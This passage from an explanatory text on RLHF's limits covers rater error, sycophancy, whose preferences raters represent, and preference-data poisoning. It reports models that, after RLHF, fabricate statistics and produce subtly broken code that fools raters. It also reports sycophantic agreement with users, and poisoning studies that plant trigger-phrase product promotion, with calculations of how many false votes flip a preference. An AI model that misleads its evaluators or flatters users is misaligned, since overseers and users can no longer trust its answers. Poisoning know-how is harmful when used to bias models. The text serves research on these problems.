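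In August 2025 OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI said a further update in October made the model better at recognising distress. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but also found that it failed to notice harmful patterns building up over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

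Some users disliked GPT-5, which they called colder, and felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI then let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

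## Honest raters who approve wrong answers

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so flattery should tempt them less than it tempted the many ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs-up on answers about their own plans and beliefs. But raters can reward accuracy only if they can recognise it, and checking a long answer takes time they often don't have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate such judgements, then measured how well people could judge the models' answers.

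### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In the first task, reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

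The models had about 7 billion parameters and went through SFT before RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments for this task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. A pilot study had shown that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 to the rest.

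| Change after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters' verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

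The figures for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. In programming, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the raters' error rate by 14.4. If accuracy stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work.

The raters' explanations of their verdicts help show what RLHF changed. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one, the model first defended answer A, then answer B. After RLHF, the model argued consistently for one answer and supported it with more plausible fabricated evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

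The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the RLHF model passed all three to five of the rater's tests. On one problem, a rater approved the RLHF model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but immediately saw that the original model's program was wrong, even though it passed 58.3%.

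### The time limit and the reward

Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 English words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour. Readers without a time limit can answer these questions, since the dataset's correct answers come from groups of three to five such readers. Raters with more time would presumably have caught many of the errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. The limit was the same before and after RLHF, however, so it can't explain the increase on its own. Laziness can't either, because raters spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

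In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Its accuracy rose, and it misled raters much less often than it did after training with a reward that imitated human judgement.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found a more serious problem in the code for the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore reward a persuasive argument but hardly a correct answer. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the original model's accuracy fell from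 about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only the Chatbot Arena version and did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining wrong answers had also become more convincing.

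*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that developers with limited computing power often have to cut texts, and that the experiment withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who have no time to read it. Some raters do lack the time. But their paper hadn't given this explanation, and most developers would treat a reward model that can't see the source text as a fault to fix. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence of what RLHF does when the reward can't depend on accuracy, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

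The programming result holds up better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward also imitated the raters fairly well. Passing the two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with a rater's verdict, not far below the 0.63 between two raters. Passing the full set of tests, which defines a correct program, had a correlation of only 0.49.

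### Agreement with a mistaken user

Many questions reveal what the user already believes, and raters can find it hard to judge an answer separately from that belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dialogues. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that raters preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

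The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that persuasively agreed with it. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts to make it as convincing as possible.

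It is harder to show how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from the ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but that the model was already sycophantic when this stage began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model versions from five open families. Versions with only pretraining rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, whereas every version with later training sometimes did. Later training includes SFT, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings either.

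Shapira and colleagues, whose measurements of reward models came up earlier, also worked out exactly when a tilt in the reward makes a model more sycophantic. Consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. In the notation used for the ideal policy, where a smaller β means stronger training, Shapira and colleagues prove that RLHF makes agreement more common exactly when

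average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

With very light training, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards, but with stronger training, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter most.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees half the time. Nine in ten of its agreeing answers sound sensible, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The rest are absurd, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. If a correction has a reward of 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the sensible agreeing answers a reward of 0.41 and the absurd ones −4.6. Training can discard the absurd answers and keep the sensible ones, so the ideal policy agrees with the user 57% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A developer who looked only at average rewards would expect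 agreement to fall, because the agreeing answers have an average reward of about −0.1.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × log(average over agreeing answers / average over correcting answers)

where the averages are those in the condition above. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example at β = 0.1 it comes to about 0.4, which nearly cancels the advantage of the sensible agreeing answers and keeps the model's rate of agreement at 50%. The calculation is the easy part. The developer also needs a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief, including agreement that the model only implies, and a policy in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced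 sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

### Length and a confident tone

Raters also tend to favor answers that look thorough or sound confident. Estimates of how much length matters vary widely. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. But according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT in chatbots.

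These findings are compatible because a policy can add length to every answer it writes, even if raters choose the longer answer only a little more often. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly enlarges a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites evidence that two ways of correcting for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

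A preference for longer answers can do harm when those answers are not also more accurate, which may be the case in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to written clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were longer but tended to score lower on the criteria most important for safety.

The best evidence on tone comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told models to write either confidently or cautiously, hid this instruction from the raters, and compared the raters' judgments with their own careful checks of 300 examples. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in confident answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

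In the same study, confidence had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. A confident tone may be appropriate for good answers, so the correlation doesn't show that raters were rewarding tone. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than other models whose answers received similar ratings. They call this finding preliminary, and Llama 2 differed from the other models in many ways besides RLHF.

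A model that learns to sound sure will make its remaining errors harder to see. This could happen even if its error rate stays the same, as in the programming experiment.

### Careless mistakes and shared ones

Some bad ratings come from people who don't try. Wen and colleagues had each person they hired judge ten practice examples, then kept 35 of 45 for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming. They removed people who agreed blindly with the model, wrote tests that couldn't work, or submitted explanations that looked like ChatGPT's. They also blocked copying from the programming page to keep raters from pasting the code into a chatbot. A company that skips such checks may unknowingly collect a chatbot's judgments instead of people's.

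But attentive people also disagree about facts. To check that their raters were reading, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt, and the raters marked it down more than 97% of the time. The same raters agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, on a different scale, among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Their agreement was 0.56 on whether a summary added facts missing from the source, and only 0.19 on whether it misreported facts in the source. Finding a misreported fact requires comparing the summary with the source in detail.

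Collecting more ratings corrects some mistakes and reinforces others. The table shows how often a majority would accept wrong answers if raters judged independently and every wrong answer were equally convincing. The calculation uses the rates at which single raters accepted wrong answers in the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task.

| Raters voting on each wrong answer | Accepted before RLHF | Accepted after RLHF |
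|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 70% |
| 5 | 44% | 84% |
| 25 | 37% | 98% |

Before RLHF, slightly more than half of the raters recognized a wrong answer as wrong, so taking a majority vote helps. After RLHF, most of them believed it, so each extra rater makes a wrong verdict more likely. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so voting would help with some and hurt with others.

A reward model has much the same effect as a vote, even when only one person judges each pair, because it fits a single rule to thousands of choices. If many raters trust a confident tone, the rule will favor confident answers. Raters who secretly use the same chatbot cause a similar problem, because their shared mistakes may look like agreement.

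Pooling raters' judgments can work well when most raters favour the better answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce three versions of each of 30 pieces of legal work, with prompts designed to make the versions differ in quality. Practising lawyers then compared the versions two at a time and chose the intended better one only 66.9% of the time. But when the researchers combined the comparisons, about 17 per pair if they were evenly divided, the resulting rankings were close to the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect. The lawyers' errors here were largely random, but Yang and colleagues point out that high agreement between raters can also mean that they are all responding to the same superficial cue.

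### Experts, time and help from AI

Developers can hire experts to catch errors that ordinary raters can't see, but experts miss errors too. Wen and colleagues' raters were experienced Python programmers, and they still accepted nearly half of the RLHF model's wrong programs. Experts are also expensive. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at about $48,500 for the 30 tasks, including time spent comparing the work and scoring it in a second way. That would be a small sum for a large AI company, but the cost would grow quickly if every subject needed ratings on the scale of RLHF.

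Giving raters more time should help them catch errors that a patient reader can find, but it isn't enough if the reward model has no access to what they read. The task-specific reward model in the reading experiment learned from people who had worked without a time limit, yet the model trained on it still became better at defending wrong answers. The raters' care didn't prevent this because the reward model didn't have the passage. Chandna and colleagues restored access to the passage and also had a program check whether each quotation appeared in it. This check directly addresses invented quotations, but they changed several things at once and didn't measure its separate effect.

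AI systems can also help raters by pointing out flaws, writing tests, dividing a task into smaller steps or arguing for opposing answers. Wen and colleagues favour this approach but caution that most research hasn't tested it on the subtle errors that mislead people. In their programming task, RLHF had already made obvious bugs less common, so a critic that found only those would have added little. It would have needed to find the unusual inputs on which a plausible program fails.

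Another option is to let an AI model judge the answers, guided by written principles. Anthropic did this for part of Claude 2's reward model, which learned about helpfulness from people and about harmlessness from AI judgements. An AI judge doesn't tire, and developers can change its instructions. Sharma and colleagues found that such a change can reduce sycophancy. They began each conversation shown to the Claude 2 reward model with an added exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The model then picked truthful answers more often, though it remained much worse than a perfect judge.

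AI judges have biases too. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices 419 times, and in 248 of those cases it chose a long answer where people preferred a concise one. But *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judges in several languages, found that both favoured longer answers, and that the humans did so slightly more. An AI judge's bias can still be harder to reduce by collecting more judgments, because the same model is likely to repeat its mistake, while a second person may notice what the first one missed.

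Written criteria do not always improve judgement either. Yang and colleagues' lawyers put the better version of a document first only 54.2% of the time when they scored each version against a detailed list of criteria, compared with 66.9% when they simply compared versions. Scoring also took more than twice as long. AI judges showed the same pattern. The result depends on those particular lists and on how the researchers had made one version better than another. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers who report that training on written criteria works better than training on preferences for tasks such as following instructions. People can usually say in advance what following an instruction requires, but much of what makes a legal argument good is hard to list.

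## Whose preferences the raters supply

More time or better tools might help a rater spot a broken program, but they won't settle whether the death penalty is just or whether a chatbot should mention faith to someone in mourning. Careful raters disagree about such questions without being mistaken, so the model's answers depend on which raters the developer asked.

### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired the 40 or so contractors who rated outputs for InstructGPT through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen answered an anonymous demographic survey. Of these, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree.

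For legal reasons, OpenAI couldn't hire raters by demographic group. It chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. This probably favoured people who shared the researchers' tastes.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the preferences of the contractors, of the researchers themselves (who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room) and of OpenAI's customers (who supplied most of the prompts). The customers had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone.

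### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option, then compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The options usually run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers numbered them and measured how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other:

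score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

A perfect match scores 1. The table compares davinci, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
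| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

After RLHF, the model matched every group's views less well, but the decline was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes. The groups it matched best changed from moderates and poorer people to liberals and richer people.

Scores fell generally because text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, not because of its politics. Concentrating probability this way lowers the score even when the option is the group's favourite. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.67, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83. This may be why ada, a much smaller text-prediction model, scored higher than davinci with every group in the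 table. Differences between groups for the same model are therefore more informative than the overall level.

Santurkar and colleagues also found that text-davinci-003's answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but lacked those groups' range of opinion. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, for example. This finding is consistent with the effect of stronger training on small majorities.

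It isn't known whether the raters caused the shift. The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble InstructGPT's young, educated contractors, and people over 65 were among those that every model matched poorly. But OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues decline to attribute the shift to the raters. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs still resembled the text-prediction models, so feedback doesn't always cause such a shift. It is also unclear whether choices between survey options predict what a model writes in conversation.

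### Letting different people choose the model

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied the raters directly. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models. The participants chose their own subjects, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

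The models' ranking depended on who scored them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Some of this is probably noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The ranking also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversies but not in open conversation, and Claude 2 did the reverse. But people disagreed even when they asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists.

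The researchers then simulated a developer who lets a panel choose one model for everybody, and checked how much other people liked the panel's choice. In the American sample:

- Larger random panels tended to choose better models than smaller ones.
- Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than the choices of 100 people drawn from everyone.
- Panels of 100 white people did better for the population as a whole than mixed panels of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white.

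The last result shows that average satisfaction can be a misleading way to judge a panel, because it can rise while a minority becomes worse off. No choice of panel could have pleased most people, since even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

### Answers that raters never see

A balanced panel of raters can only choose among the answers it is shown. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The main analysis covered two scales, one from traditional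 and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests, and in English nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. That figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer. Each person's score is also based on only a few choices, so some of the variation is due to chance.

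The effect on training data is easier to establish. When a model wrote four answers to a request independently, only 15% of the sets on average included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. A mourner who would like a reply that mentions faith can't reveal that preference by choosing among four secular replies. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

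They tested the consequences by having GPT-4o pick answers according to one set of values at a time and training Llama models on its choices. When the answers had been written independently, the trained models expressed those values hardly better than the originals, even when the answers came from PRISM's 21 models. Models trained on choices among deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results for both kinds of data, so its biases are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

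### Counting choices without their strength

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. A minority can afford college only with the grant.

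Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, which leaves out the grant, and 40% prefer answer B, which explains it. The table gives invented values for how much each answer is worth to each group. In the second row, the majority has the stronger preference.

| | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average worth | Raters choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority, strong minority | A: 6, B: 5 | A: 1, B: 9 | A: 4.0, B: 6.6 | 60% |
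| Strong majority, mild minority | A: 9, B: 1 | A: 5, B: 6 | A: 7.4, B: 3.0 | 60% |

B is better on average in the first case and much worse in the second, but the comparisons are identical, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result for both. A's reward is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training then enlarges this lead, as it does for nearly tied answers. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 gives A 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer the other answer therefore get it only 2% of the time, and they don't get a compromise either.

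This example assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. If they instead choose with the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes, the strength of their preferences affects the vote count. In the first row, a majority rater with a gap of 1 would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost never pick it. A's share would fall to about 44%, and B would win. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that even with such randomness, comparisons don't contain enough information to guarantee the best average result for a mixed population. The paper finds that DPO and RLHF share this limitation.

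### How a third answer changes the winner

With more than two answers, the outcome can also differ from a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with hidden context, standard reward models rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

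Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores B about 0.3 higher than A, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this outcome among the known failures of Borda counts. One could also defend the result, since every rater ranks B first or second and 40% rank A last.

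C's influence is harder to defend. Hardly anyone would want the model to say C, but A would win if C were not in the data. The answers a developer happens to sample can therefore determine which of two other answers wins, as well as limit what raters can ask for. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority falsely ranked B last, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

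Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count agrees with average worth when disagreement is just random variation that is similar for every answer. The two can differ when one answer matters enormously to a few people, as with the grant. They also prove that no deterministic method of computing scores from comparisons alone can always recover the average.

Scores such as PRISM's slider positions do record how strong a preference is. But people use scales differently, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

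### Proposed remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to recruit a representative sample. Pay for PRISM's participants came to only about £16,000, estimated from the hourly rate and average time, but the recruitment site offered census-matched samples for just two countries, Britain and the United States. Zhang and colleagues later collected a much larger set of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. They paid $28–90 an hour, and only 2,215 of the participants were in the samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Even in a perfectly representative sample, a majority with mild preferences could outvote a minority who feel strongly. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a text affects most, though someone would have to decide who those people are.

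Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives some evidence that this would make a difference. It collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently. However, each reward model would learn from less data. If OpenAI had divided InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts equally among ten groups, each group would have had 3,300.

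*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoids that expense by turning answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan found that models trained on this data represented their national values better. But the comparisons are only estimates of what people would choose. A country is also a crude grouping when its citizens disagree as much as those in Zhang and colleagues' survey did, and a model made for one group can affect people outside it.

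Personalisation avoids having to define groups, but it needs many judgements from each person. The median participant made 67 comparisons for Zhang and colleagues and 19 for PRISM, far more than most chatbot users would volunteer. Describing the user in the prompt requires less data from each person. When Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups, most models moved somewhat closer to each group but still matched some better than others. They also warn that personalised models could create echo chambers. A model that adapts to someone's values may also adapt to their false beliefs, as the simulated users who rewarded harmful advice showed.

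Published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, leave less to the taste of individual raters and let outsiders see what they are objecting to. But a small group usually writes them too, and raters still have to interpret them. Rules are also easiest to write where people already agree. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86–89, with little disagreement. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely.

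A developer can also keep one reward model but train it to estimate the range of scores that different raters would give an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method works without a record of who the raters were. But if it were applied to disputes about values, a small group could block any answer it strongly disliked, including one that most people needed.

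### The people who write the corpus

A corpus also over-represents people who publish a lot. Santurkar and colleagues found that the text-prediction models all resembled roughly the same groups, namely moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. They suggest this is because the models learned from similar pools of internet writers. Kirk and colleagues point out that these writers take part involuntarily, whereas raters know they are giving feedback. A developer who notices that no rater is over 65 can recruit older raters, but can't collect text that older people never wrote.

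Predicting text has the advantage of preserving disagreement, because the model's output contains each view about as often as the corpus does. Later training can make a view rare without erasing it. Llama 3.3, which had been through that training, wrote answers with traditional values far more often when Zhang and colleagues asked it for a diverse set of answers.

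## Deliberately false ratings by paid raters and by users

A rater with unusual values still gives the developer accurate information about at least one person's preferences. But someone who wants a model to praise a product, repeat a rumour or write unsafe code can submit ratings that don't reflect their real preferences. The number of false ratings they need depends on the number of honest ones they have to outweigh.

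### How many votes it takes

If 70% of raters prefer answer B to answer A, the Bradley–Terry formula sets B's reward higher than A's by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If 20% of the ratings instead come from attackers who vote for A, B's share falls to 56% and the gap shrinks to log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The gap reaches zero at about 29% false votes. An attacker who can alter existing ratings needs fewer false votes, because reversing 20% of the ratings, all originally for B, also produces a tie.

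Few attackers could supply 29% of a large company's ratings, but most would care about only one subject. Suppose 200 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons concern that subject, with 140 votes for B and 60 for A. The table shows the effect of an attacker adding votes for A. The last column uses the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often.

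| False votes added | Share of all data | B's lead in reward | How often the ideal policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.85 | 0.02% |
| 40 | 0.04% | 0.34 | 3% |
| 80 | 0.08% | 0 | 50% |
| 120 | 0.12% | −0.25 | 93% |

Eighty votes erase the preference, and 40 more nearly reverse the model's behaviour. Eighty votes would have been less than a tenth of an average InstructGPT contractor's work.

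The calculation treats the subject in isolation, but a reward model applies what it learns about one subject to others. Thousands of honest votes for accurate answers elsewhere might protect the subject under attack, or the false votes might distort the model's scores on related questions. We need experiments to find out which happens.

### Paid raters and public collections of ratings

An attacker could supply false comparisons without being hired as a rater, by slipping them into a public collection. Developers often train on these collections because collecting comparisons is expensive. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an attack could make a model mention a chosen subject in a favourable or unfavourable light, using six subjects that included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees.

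They added 2,000 comparisons to part of HH-RLHF (4.6% of the original number) and 3,500 to a larger collection built from votes on Reddit answers (1%). This attacker had more power than an ordinary rater because they also supplied the slanted answers. Some of those answers also went into the SFT data.

The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model learned to imitate it. They counted an attack as successful if the slanted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers by the end. Attacks succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of subject, slant and collection. Praise was easier to introduce than criticism. In 10 of the 12 favourable cases, the subject appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers, while in five of the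 unfavourable ones it appeared in 3% or fewer.

These percentages probably overstate what a user would see, since they count only the answers that the slanted reward model scored highest. People would also quickly notice a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in nearly every conversation. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive, but they didn't test a version limited to relevant questions, where the praise would be harder to notice.

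The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on honest comparisons, would not have exposed the attack, because accuracy stayed at about 72% for HH-RLHF and 73% for the Reddit collection. But after the attack, the reward model preferred the planted answer to the one raters had originally chosen in 88% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, up from 22%, and in 90% on the Reddit collection, up from 65%. The 65% starting figure suggests that some of the planted answers' appeal came from their quality, since a language model had written them and Reddit users had written the originals.

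Models differ greatly in how easily false comparisons change them. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF to promote one of four subjects and trained 21 models with DPO. They measured how much more often each model mentioned the subject when a set phrase appeared in the request. The average increase ranged from 0.7 to about 82 percentage points across models. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families.

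| Family | Smaller model | Increase (points) | Larger model | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 8 | 14 billion | 78 |
| OLMo | 1 billion | 10 | 7 billion | 15 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 11 | 9 billion | 9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 billion | 2 | 9 billion | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 67 | 13 billion | 12 |

A model's size does not reliably protect it. The effect also varied by subject. The same share of altered data raised the smaller Llama 2 model's mentions of Donald Trump by 96 points and its mentions of Tesla by 4. A developer who tested resistance on one subject would therefore learn little about resistance on another.

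Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly linearly with that share. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their fitted line gives mentions in 0.06% of answers with no altered data, 0.07% when 0.1% of the data is altered, 0.25% at 1% and about 4.5% at 3%. Mentions grow quickly as the share rises, but they barely increase at 0.1%, which seems to contradict the researchers' conclusion that even a tiny share can substantially change a model.

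In another test, they altered 5% of a different collection to make answers worse in one respect. When the set phrase was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. It seems easier to make a model unhelpful than dishonest, at least with reversed ratings.

### RLHF and DPO under attack

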